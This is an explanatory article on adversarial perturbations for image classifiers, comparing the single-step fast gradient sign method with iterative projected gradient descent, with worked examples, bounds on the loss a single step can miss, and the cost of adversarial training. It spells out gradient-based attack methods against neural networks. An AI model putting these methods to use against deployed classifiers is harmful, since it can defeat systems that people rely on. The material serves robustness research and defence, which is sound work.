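# Single-Step and Iterative Adversarial Perturbations: When They Agree and What Agreement Says About Smoothness

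## What are single-step and iterative perturbations, and what would it mean for them to match?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the class that the classifier GoogLeNet assigned to a photograph by moving every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store. Random changes of that size cause far fewer errors.

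An attacker who knows the network's weights can find an adversarial perturbation by following the gradient of the network's error, either in one large step or in many small ones. On some networks the two methods produce nearly the same perturbation, while on others the single step increases the error much less. The result depends on the shape of the error surface around the image, so comparing the two methods gives some information about how smooth the network is as a function of its input.

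### The loss and the budget

A classifier with weights θ takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and returns one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where y is the true class. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the true class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, normally gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. With the weights held fixed, the same algorithm gives the derivative with respect to the pixels. This is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ. It has one entry for every pixel value, and it points where the loss rises fastest.

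The attacker must also keep the perturbation within a budget, ε. Under the l-infinity norm, no single value may change by more than ε, so the permitted images fill a box around the original, and each value can change by the full ε regardless of the others. Under the l2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation may not exceed ε, so the permitted images fill a ball, and a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the rest. The two kinds of ε are not comparable. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74. Some papers write the l-infinity budget on the 0–255 scale and others on the 0–1 scale, so "8" and "8/255" usually mean the same thing.

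### One step

If the perturbation δ is small, the loss at x + δ is roughly J(x) + δ·∇ₓJ, a straight-line approximation. Inside the l-infinity box that expression is easy to maximise: each pixel moves by the full ε, upwards where its gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

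A pixel with a tiny gradient entry moves exactly as far as a pixel with a huge one. Under the l2 budget the best move on the same approximation runs along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, list this version among the single-step methods they tried:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\frac{\nabla_x J(x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x, y) \rVert_2}.$$

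Both formulas use the input gradient only at the clean image, so their results don't depend on how the gradient changes between that image and the edge of the perturbation budget.

### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a shorter step, recompute the gradient and go on from there. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method. It starts at the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats

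$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\},$$

where α is the step size and the clipping returns each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, has almost the same update:

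$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big).$$

Here Π is projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. The word "descent" in PGD's name is slightly off, since the attacker climbs the loss by descending on its negative. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that clipping and projection are the same operation for an l-infinity budget. In practice the two methods differ mainly in where they start, since PGD usually begins at a random point inside the box.

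The table shows one update to three pixels on the 0–255 scale, partway through a PGD run with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2.

| Stage | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 40 | 252 |
| Current value | 107 | 36 | 254 |
| Input gradient at the current image | 0.03 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| After the step of 2 | 109 | 34 | 256 |
| After projection to within 8 of the original | 108 | 34 | 256 |
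| After clipping to 0–255 | 108 | 34 | 255 |

Pixel A has reached the edge of the budget, and pixel C has reached the limit of the valid pixel range. Pixel B is at neither limit, and it will reverse direction if its gradient entry changes sign at the next iteration. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot reverse a pixel's direction. Under an l2 budget, the update uses the normalised gradient instead of the gradient's sign, and projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it exceeds that length.

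In PGD, the step size and the number of steps together determine how far the perturbation can travel. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Most users allow more travel than that. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2 for a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These settings leave room for a pixel to move partway across the allowed range and then reverse. More steps do not always make the attack stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, often at a lower value than a better step-size schedule reaches.

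A random start matters because the loss can have many separate peaks inside the box, and a climb from the clean image reaches only one of them. With restarts, the attacker runs PGD from several random points and counts the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

The natural measure of an attack's compute is the number of gradient computations, each consisting of one forward and one backward pass through the network. FGSM takes one, PGD with K steps (PGD-K) takes K, and R runs of PGD-K take K × R. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues tested their most robust MNIST network against all three. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under twenty runs of 100-step PGD, which took 2,000 gradient computations per image.

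These methods were developed in under three years. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser too slow to use routinely during training. In December 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. They also trained on FGSM's output, which cut one MNIST network's error rate on FGSM perturbations from 89.4% to 17.9%. The basic iterative method followed in July 2016. That November its inventors scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, but they used single-step perturbations because iterative ones took more computation and brought no benefit in their trials. In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues found that iterative perturbations did help on smaller images, where training on PGD produced networks that withstood iterative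 attacks. The accuracies in these papers are now out of date, but the update rules are still in daily use, and Tao and colleagues printed them in the same form in December 2025.

### Why one step in place of ten would matter

Adversarial training is the main reason why anyone wants the two methods to agree. It means training a network on perturbed inputs that the training program recomputes at every update. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimisation over weights of a maximum over perturbations, and recent work such as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still states it that way:

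$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The attacker's inner problem is to find the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss at the current weights. The trainer's outer problem is to adjust the weights so that this highest loss, averaged over the training images, becomes small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer runs PGD, treats its result as the maximum, and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for differentiable functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds here, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. The trainer cannot store the perturbations and reuse them, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*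 (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can change the worst perturbation abruptly.

The inner problem takes a lot of computation. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) estimates that training with PGD-K takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eleven times as much for PGD-10. For FGSM the factor is two, a figure that *Fast is better than free* (2020) also gives. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a more detailed count for TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. An attack step computes gradients for the image but not for the weights, so its backward pass takes only about as much computation as a forward pass. Ten steps therefore take the equivalent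 of 20 forward passes out of a total of 27, compared with a total of 3 for ordinary training. Using one step instead of ten would reduce the total from 27 to 9.

Measured times fit these estimates. In 2019, *Adversarial Training for Free!* reported that 7-step training of a CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one graphics processor. Zhao and Bagchi (*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, 2025) fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a more recent type of image network, in 2.26 hours without perturbations and 13.50 hours with PGD-7. Across their experiments, FGSM took about a quarter of the time of PGD-7, as the K + 1 rule predicts (2 versus 8).

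Using a single step saves computation, but this is useful only if the step approximates the inner maximum well. Otherwise, training may lower the loss at one point of the box while it stays high elsewhere, and the network may end up with no protection against attack, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 0.00% accuracy under attack after FGSM training and about 50% after PGD-10 training.

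Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a given attack at a given budget, and the number means little unless both are stated. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 87.3% on clean images. At a budget of 8, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Each score under attack is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack at that budget, since a better attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Many researchers therefore now report results under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients.

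### Three senses of agreement

To say that FGSM and PGD "match" on an image can mean three different things.

*Direction agreement* compares the perturbations themselves. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If both perturbations use the full l-infinity budget for every pixel value, the cosine is 2p − 1, where p is the share of pixel values that the two methods push the same way. In that case, a cosine of 0.5 means that they agree on three values in four.

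*Loss agreement* compares how much damage they do: the loss after FGSM should be close to the loss after PGD.

*Outcome agreement* means that two attacks cause the same errors on the same images. Equal robust accuracy is limited evidence of this, because two attacks that each fool the model on 50 of 100 images might succeed on entirely different ones.

A made-up case with two pixels and a budget of 1 shows how the senses come apart. Suppose that a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) raises the loss by

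$$\delta_1 + \delta_2^2 + 0.01\,\delta_2.$$

At the clean image the gradient is (1, 0.01). Both entries are positive, so FGSM goes to the corner (1, 1), where the loss has risen by 2.01. If PGD starts at a random point with δ₂ = −0.3, the loss there rises as δ₂ becomes more negative, so PGD ends at the corner (1, −1), where the loss has risen by 1.99. The two increases differ by 1%, but the perturbations are perpendicular. If the classifier errs once the loss has risen by 1.5, both attacks succeed, so their outcomes match too. If it errs only once the loss has risen by 2.00, FGSM succeeds and PGD fails, even though the perturbations and their losses are the same as before.

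Real networks behave like this too. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same image from random starts. The runs reached nearly equal losses at points whose directions were close to 90° apart. Since runs of the same method can differ this much, a low cosine between FGSM and a randomly started PGD doesn't by itself mean that the single step has failed.

Two perturbations can also have similar directions but produce different losses, because a cosine gives every pixel the same weight and the loss does not. Perturbations that differ on 5% of the values have a cosine of 0.9, but the loss may be most sensitive to those values. With more than two classes, even equal loss doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct. A true-class probability of 0.4 gives a correct prediction if two other classes have 0.3 each, but an error if one other class has 0.6.

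Zhao and Bagchi measured a version of all three on fine-tuned transformers, using the cosine, the ratio of the losses and the ratio of the robust accuracies. All of them fell as the budget grew. Which one matters depends on the purpose. The training objective contains only the value of the inner maximum, so a different perturbation that reaches the same loss is good enough for a single training update. Someone who wants to use FGSM as a quick test of a finished network needs outcome agreement on each image.

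## Under what conditions does one large step equal many small steps?

FGSM and PGD give the same perturbation if PGD starts from the clean image and takes enough steps to reach the edge of the budget, and no entry of the input gradient changes sign along the way. The entries may still change in size, and the loss may curve sharply.

### The exact case

Let g be the input gradient at the clean image, with no entry exactly zero, and let s be the list of its signs. FGSM returns the perturbation εs. Now run PGD from the clean image with K steps of size α. The first step gives αs. If the gradient there has the same signs, the second step gives 2αs, and so on. After t steps the perturbation is

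$$\delta_t = \min(t\alpha, \epsilon)\, s,$$

because projection stops every entry at ±ε once it gets there. If Kα is at least ε, PGD ends at εs, the same corner of the box that FGSM reached in one step.

In this case, PGD visits only points on the straight line from the clean image to the corner, so the loss elsewhere in the box doesn't affect the result. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that this corner has the highest loss. Suppose that changing two pixels by a and b raises the loss by 2a + 0.1b − ab + b²/2, with ε = 1. On the line a = b, the first gradient entry falls from 2 to 1 and the second stays at 0.1. Both entries are always positive there, so both methods go to (1, 1), which raises the loss by 1.6, although (1, −1) would raise it by 3.4.

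If the gradient's signs stay the same throughout the box, the FGSM corner that both attacks reach is the true maximum, because moving any pixel in the direction of its sign raises the loss from any starting point. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* gives a stricter condition, that the gradient is constant inside the box. This makes the loss exactly linear, which is sufficient but not necessary for FGSM to be optimal.

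### A curved loss with fixed signs

A linear classifier with two classes shows why linearity of the loss is not necessary. Let the score be w·x + c and the label y be +1 or −1, so that the margin m = y(w·x + c) is positive when the answer is correct. The logistic loss and its input gradient are

$$J = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \nabla_x J = -\frac{y}{1 + e^{m}}\, w.$$

The fraction 1/(1 + eᵐ) changes as the image moves but is always positive, so the gradient has the same signs as −yw everywhere. One step and many steps therefore end at the same corner for every budget, and the loss is highest at that corner.

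The loss can curve a lot between the clean image and the perturbed one. If the margin starts at 2 and the attack lowers it by 4, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13, while the straight-line approximation at the clean image predicts a rise to only 0.60. FGSM relies on that approximation but still finds the best perturbation, because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

With three or more classes, linear scores no longer guarantee that one large step equals many small ones. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss mixes the classes' weights in proportions set by the current probabilities. If a pixel favours one wrong class and counts against another, its gradient can change sign when the second class overtakes the first. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by attacking each wrong class separately, maximising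 the difference between that class's score and the true class's score. The paper proves that, for linear scores, trying every wrong class finds the optimal perturbation. Because the difference is also linear, one FGSM step per wrong class is enough.

### How much curvature a pixel can tolerate

For a general loss, the question is how far each gradient entry can move before it reaches zero. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, describes this movement. If the loss is quadratic, gradient entry i at the perturbation δ is

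$$g_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

No δⱼ exceeds ε in size, so the sum cannot exceed ε times the sum of the absolute values in row i of H. The sign of entry i is therefore the same everywhere in the box if

$$|g_i| > \epsilon \sum_j |H_{ij}|.$$

If the loss isn't quadratic, the same argument works with the largest value of the row sum anywhere in the box. The argument needs second derivatives, which don't exist at the kinks of networks built from piecewise-linear units. For these networks, one can check directly whether entry i of the gradient can change by more than |gᵢ| within the box.

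The condition is stricter than necessary because it allows for the worst combination of changes to all the pixels. On the line that FGSM follows, the terms in each row of the Hessian have fixed signs and may cancel. Entry i keeps its sign on that line if |gᵢ| + t sᵢ(Hs)ᵢ stays positive for every t up to ε. In the earlier two-pixel example, the second row of the Hessian is (−1, 1). Its absolute values sum to 2, which is far too large for a gradient entry of 0.1 to meet the condition. But its signed sum along the line is zero, so the entry keeps its sign and the two methods reach the same corner, even though that corner isn't the best one.

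Other things being equal, gradient entries with small magnitudes change sign first. FGSM moves those pixels as far as all the others, so a little curvature can noticeably change the perturbation's direction while barely changing the loss.

A second example shows the condition failing at a definite budget. Let the increase in loss be

$$L = 3a + 1.2b - 2ab.$$

The gradient is (3 − 2b, 1.2 − 2a), and the absolute values in each row of the Hessian sum to 2. The first entry of the gradient is guaranteed to keep its sign if ε is below 1.5. The second is guaranteed to keep its sign only if 2ε is below 1.2, so ε must be below 0.6.

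At ε = 0.5, both methods reach (0.5, 0.5), where L is 1.6, the highest value in the box. At ε = 1, FGSM reaches (1, 1), where L is 2.2. The table shows PGD's path from the clean image with steps of 0.25.

| Steps taken | Perturbation (a, b) | Gradient there | Loss increase | Cosine with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 1.2) | 0 | – |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.2) | 1.60 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.5, −0.3) | 2.03 | 1 |
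| 4 | (1, 0.5) | (2, −0.8) | 2.60 | 0.95 |
| 6 | (1, 0) | (3, −0.8) | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| 8 | (1, −0.5) | (4, −0.8) | 3.40 | 0.32 |
| 10 | (1, −1) | (5, −0.8) | 3.80 | 0 |

The second pixel rises for three steps and then reverses because the first pixel has moved past 0.6. PGD ends at the best corner of the box, where its perturbation is perpendicular to FGSM's and produces a 73% higher loss increase. If PGD has enough steps, the cosine between the two perturbations falls from 1 to 0 as the budget ε passes 0.6. The best corner also changes there from (ε, ε) to (ε, −ε), with both giving a loss increase of 1.8 at ε = 0.6.

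A shorter step would not improve FGSM in this example. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) finds the best step length along the sign direction for a quadratic loss by comparing the gradient at the start with the gradient after a trial step, which shows how quickly the slope along that line is falling. Here the slope starts at 4.2 and falls by 4 for each unit of step length, so the best length is 1.05. That is more than the budget allows, so the full step already reaches the best allowed point on the line. Adjusting the step length helps when FGSM overshoots a peak, but it cannot reverse the change to one pixel alone, which this example requires.

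### The l2 budget

Under an l2 budget, both methods follow the normalised gradient instead of its signs. They produce the same perturbation if the gradient's direction, though not necessarily its length, stays constant along the ray from the clean image in the direction of g. PGD then stays on this ray and ends at the perturbation εg/‖g‖₂, provided again that its steps add up to at least ε.

For a quadratic loss, this requires Hg to be a multiple of g, and the gradient must not shrink to zero before the edge of the budget. Almost any other curvature turns the gradient a little. Teymourian and colleagues give the size of the turn for a short step α in a direction v:

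$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \frac{\lVert (Hv)_{\perp g} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2},$$

where the cosine is between the gradients before and after the step, and the subscript marks the part of Hv perpendicular to g. The part along g changes only the gradient's length.

Exact agreement is much rarer under the l2 norm than under l-infinity, because taking signs discards small changes in the gradient, whereas normalising keeps them. For example, with the loss L = 3a + 1.2b − 2ab and ε = 0.5, the single-step and iterative l-infinity methods agree exactly. With an l2 bound of the same size, the single step goes to (0.46, 0.19) and raises the loss by 1.44, while PGD with many small steps converges to about (0.50, 0.03) and raises it by 1.50. The cosine similarity between the two l2 perturbations is 0.95.

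### How much loss a single step can miss

Sign changes are a question of direction. For training, the more useful quantity is the loss that FGSM fails to reach, and a bound on it needs no second derivatives. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from its straight-line approximation anywhere in the budget:

$$\gamma = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \big| J(x + \delta) - J(x) - \delta \cdot g \big|.$$

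This is the linearity error. Let δ* be the best perturbation in the box and δ_F the FGSM perturbation. Then

$$J(x + \delta^*) \le J(x) + \delta^* \cdot g + \gamma \le J(x) + \delta_F \cdot g + \gamma \le J(x + \delta_F) + 2\gamma.$$

The first and third inequalities follow from the definition of γ. The second holds because FGSM maximises the straight-line approximation over all permitted perturbations. The highest loss within the budget therefore exceeds the FGSM loss by at most 2γ, so PGD's advantage over FGSM is also at most 2γ, whatever PGD's step size or starting point. The same argument holds for the l2 budget, with the normalised gradient step in place of FGSM and γ taken over the l2 ball.

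The argument also shows that the largest possible increase in loss lies within γ of the maximum of δ·g. *Partial Differential Equation Regularization for Supervised Machine Learning* (Oberman, 2019) gives this maximum as ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries for the l-infinity budget, and ε times the gradient's Euclidean length for the l2 budget.

The factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general. With one pixel, a budget of 1 and a loss increase of 0.01a − a³, γ is 1. FGSM moves to a = 1, where the increase is −0.99, while the best point, a = −1, gives +0.99. The gap is 1.98, close to the bound of 2γ = 2. The bound can also be far larger than the actual gap. In the logistic example above, where the margin fell from 2 to −2, γ is 1.52, so the bound is 3.05, but the actual gap is zero.

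The function L = 3a + 1.2b − 2ab differs from its linear approximation by 2|ab|, so γ = 2ε². The table compares the bound with the actual gap.

| Budget ε | Gain that FGSM predicts | γ | Bound 2γ | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

For any quadratic loss, doubling the budget ε doubles the predicted gain and quadruples γ, because the linear term grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε². On a smooth loss with a nonzero gradient, a small enough budget therefore makes the bound on the gap an arbitrarily small fraction of the predicted gain.

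Finding γ requires maximising over the box. Qin and colleagues estimated it with 50 gradient steps, which may stop short of the true maximum, so twice the measured γ is a good indication of how far FGSM can fall short, but not a guarantee. Their estimates on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 0.1 to about 10, depending on how many PGD steps the networks had been trained with. At 0.1, FGSM would reach a cross-entropy loss within about 0.2 of the maximum, while at 10 the bound would be too loose to be much use.

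A small γ keeps the losses of the single-step and iterative perturbations close, but the perturbations may point in different directions. If many gradient entries are close to zero, even slight curvature can flip the perturbation's sign at those pixels, so the two perturbations can differ widely while their losses remain within 2γ of each other.

### Detecting sign changes from the perturbation's length

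For one choice of step size, the length of the finished perturbation shows whether any signs changed. Start at the clean image and take T steps of size ε/T. No pixel can leave the budget, so projection does nothing, and the perturbation is the average of the steps' sign vectors multiplied by ε:

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

Each sign vector has d entries of ±1, where d is the number of pixel values, so its squared length is d. The product of two of them is d times the cosine between them. Squaring the sum gives

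$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}{\epsilon^2 d} = \frac{1}{T^2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{u=1}^{T} \cos(s_t, s_u).$$

The left side is the perturbation's squared length divided by its largest possible value. The right side is the mean cosine over all pairs of steps, including each step paired with itself. The ratio is 1 only if every step has the same signs, in which case the perturbation equals FGSM's.

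Suppose an iterative attack takes four sign-gradient steps of 0.25 from the origin on L = 3a + 1.2b − 2ab, with ε = 1. The first three steps have signs (+, +) and the fourth has (+, −), so the final perturbation is (1, 0.5). Its squared length is 1.25, which is 0.625 of the maximum of 2. This fraction equals the mean cosine between steps. Of the 16 ordered pairs of steps, including each step paired with itself, ten have a cosine of 1 and six have a cosine of 0, so the mean is 0.625.

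Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, found this connection for a different iterative attack. The Frank-Wolfe method moves the current perturbation part of the way towards the corner that the current gradient favours. At step k, counting from zero, it covers a fraction c/(c + k) of the distance, with c greater than 1. The result is again ε times an average of sign vectors, but later steps have more weight. Writing the weights as wₗ, the relation becomes

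$$\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\epsilon \sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{1 - 2 \sum_{l<j} w_l w_j \,(1 - \cos(s_l, s_j))}.$$

Equal weights would turn this into the identity above, but the two attacks would still differ because they compute their gradients at different points. The first Frank-Wolfe fraction is 1, so the attack first jumps to the FGSM corner, and its second gradient shows whether any signs have changed there. PGD with small steps approaches the corner gradually. For both attacks, full length means that no sign changed at any point where the attack computed a gradient.

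Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also bound how far the final perturbation can be from FGSM's. In units of ε√d, the distance is at most √((T − 1)η), where η is the fraction by which the perturbation's squared length falls short of its maximum. A perturbation of nearly full length must therefore be close to FGSM's. The bound is correct for equal weights, but they state it for increasing weights, for which the constant is too small. With c = 2 and ε = 1, two Frank-Wolfe steps on L = 3a + 1.2b − 2ab lead to (1, 1) and then to (1, −1/3). Here η = 0.44, so the bound is 0.67, but the actual distance is 0.94. Multiplying the bound by √2 corrects it in this case, and it remains true in general that a perturbation of nearly full length must be close to FGSM's.

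In ordinary PGD, the steps can add up to more than ε, so the perturbation's final length no longer shows whether any pixel reversed direction. The ten-step run in the table above ended at (1, −1), which has full length even though the second pixel had reversed. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also note that PGD reaches full length trivially when the step size is large enough.

### Disagreement that comes from the attack settings

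These results assume that both attacks start at the clean image, that PGD can travel far enough, and that both attacks treat the limits of the pixel range in the same way. When one of these assumptions fails, the two perturbations can differ even if the loss is exactly linear.

On a linear loss, every pixel should end at one particular edge of its allowed range, but a random start may place it near the opposite edge, almost 2ε away. If the steps add up to only ε, half of the pixels on average fall short. The perturbation then achieves 75% of the possible gain on average, and its cosine similarity with the FGSM perturbation is about 0.92 for an image with many pixels.

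*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* contains an exact formula for the length of a perturbation made of a random start and one step of size α. With r = α/ε between 0 and 2, the expected squared length is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}{\epsilon^2 d} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{r^2}{2} - \frac{r^3}{6}.$$

On a linear loss, covering the distance α in one step or in several gives the same result, so the formula also applies to PGD. At r = 1 the share is 0.67. At r = 1.25, the step size that *Fast is better than free* recommends, the share is 0.79 and the cosine with FGSM is about 0.97. Both reach 1 at r = 2, when every pixel can cross the whole box.

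The comparison also depends on whether added noise counts as part of the perturbation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) points out that it does with a random start, but that with noise augmentation it counts as part of the image. With noise augmentation, the box is centred on the noisy image and both attacks can start there, so the exact result applies again.

If the loss has more than one peak, the result can still depend on the random start even when the steps can travel farther. Gowal and colleagues describe a classifier with a single input pixel and linear scores for three classes. The loss rises towards both ends of the permitted interval because a different wrong class gains at each end. Half of the random starts lead to the end where the classifier errs and half to the end where it is still right, so two attempts find the error with a probability of 75%. In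 a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two restarts found 96.16% of the errors that existed.

If PGD starts at the clean image and its steps add up to less than ε, it stops short of the corner of the ε-ball that FGSM reaches. On a linear loss, ten steps of ε/20 move in the same direction as FGSM (cosine similarity 1) but raise the loss by only half as much. FGSM then looks like the stronger attack, but only because PGD's steps were too few or too small.

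Travel of exactly ε can have the opposite effect and hide disagreement. The run in the table had a cosine of 0.95 with FGSM after four steps of 0.25, and it took six more steps to fall to 0. A pixel that moves almost to one edge before reversing needs close to 3ε of travel to reach the other edge. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts set the step size of their PGD attacks to 2.5ε/K, which gives a total travel of 2.5ε. A popular version of PGD combines sign steps, the cross-entropy loss and a fixed step size of around ε/10. Gowal and colleagues reported in 2019 that this combination had been suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over the previous year.

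Clipping to the valid pixel range does not by itself make the two attacks disagree, as long as both attacks clip. The permitted images still form a box, though it is no longer centred on the original image, and both attacks reach the same corner of it if the gradient signs stay constant.

Comparing a clipped PGD perturbation with the unclipped formula ε sign(g) can make the two methods seem to disagree when only the clipping differs. Suppose a tenth of the pixel values are already at a limit and their gradients point outwards. PGD cannot move those values, but the formula changes them by the full ε. If the loss is linear and no other pixel is near a limit, the cosine is √0.9, or about 0.95. Clipping also shortens the perturbation, so the length test would falsely indicate sign changes. Images with large areas of pure black or white, such as handwritten digits, are the most affected.

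## Why does a single step work on neural networks at all?

The signs of a deep network's input gradient can change within the perturbation budget. Even so, FGSM reliably fooled many kinds of classifiers in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, although they are non-linear overall. Researchers had previously attributed adversarial examples to extreme non-linearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

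### Small changes that add up

Take a linear score w·x. As with the loss gradient in FGSM, the largest change comes from moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = \epsilon m n,$$

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The budget limits each pixel separately, so a larger image allows a larger total change even though no pixel moves any further.

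Suppose an image has 3,072 values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255. Changing one value by ε changes the score by only 0.0003, but changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by 0.96. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is 0.017. The aligned perturbation is about 55 times as effective (the square root of 3,072), which is why random noise of the same size does so little damage.

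The total grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size as the image grows, but networks usually start with smaller weights when they have more inputs. With weights of size 1/√n, the aligned change is ε√n, which is 1.7 for 3,072 values and 12 for the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input. The random change is about 0.03 in both cases.

Linear models are vulnerable to a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They expected deep networks to behave similarly because engineers choose components that are easy to optimise, and these are mostly close to linear. The ReLU, the most common activation function, outputs max(0, t), which has two straight pieces. When Goodfellow's team moved one digit image along the FGSM direction, a deep network's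 class scores were visibly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of values.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also reports that, on perturbations made for a deep network, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the network in 84.6% of the cases where both erred. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. This is indirect evidence that the deep network and the linear classifier share a linear component. An FGSM success shows only that the loss rose far enough along one direction, which can also happen when the loss is strongly curved.

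### One gradient step on a random network

Mathematicians later made the argument precise for networks with random weights, roughly the state of a network before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\, \psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\, \psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

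The network has d inputs and k hidden units. Each hidden unit computes w·x and applies an activation function ψ. The network adds the results with random signs a = ±1 to produce the output f, whose sign gives the class. The weights are normally distributed with variance 1/d, so each weight vector has a length of about 1. The input has length √d, as it would if a typical entry had size 1.

Each product w·x then has a typical size of 1. The sum contains k such terms with random signs, so its size is about √k, and dividing by √k leaves an output of about 1. The gradient is

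$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{a_1\, \psi'(w_1 \cdot x)\, w_1 + \dots + a_k\, \psi'(w_k \cdot x)\, w_k}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The gradient is a sum of k vectors of roughly unit length, again with random signs, so its length is also about 1. Moving against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output by about 1 for each unit of distance, and a step of constant length is enough to change the sign. That step is 1/√d of the input's length, which is about 1.8% for d = 3,072 and 0.26% for d = 150,528.

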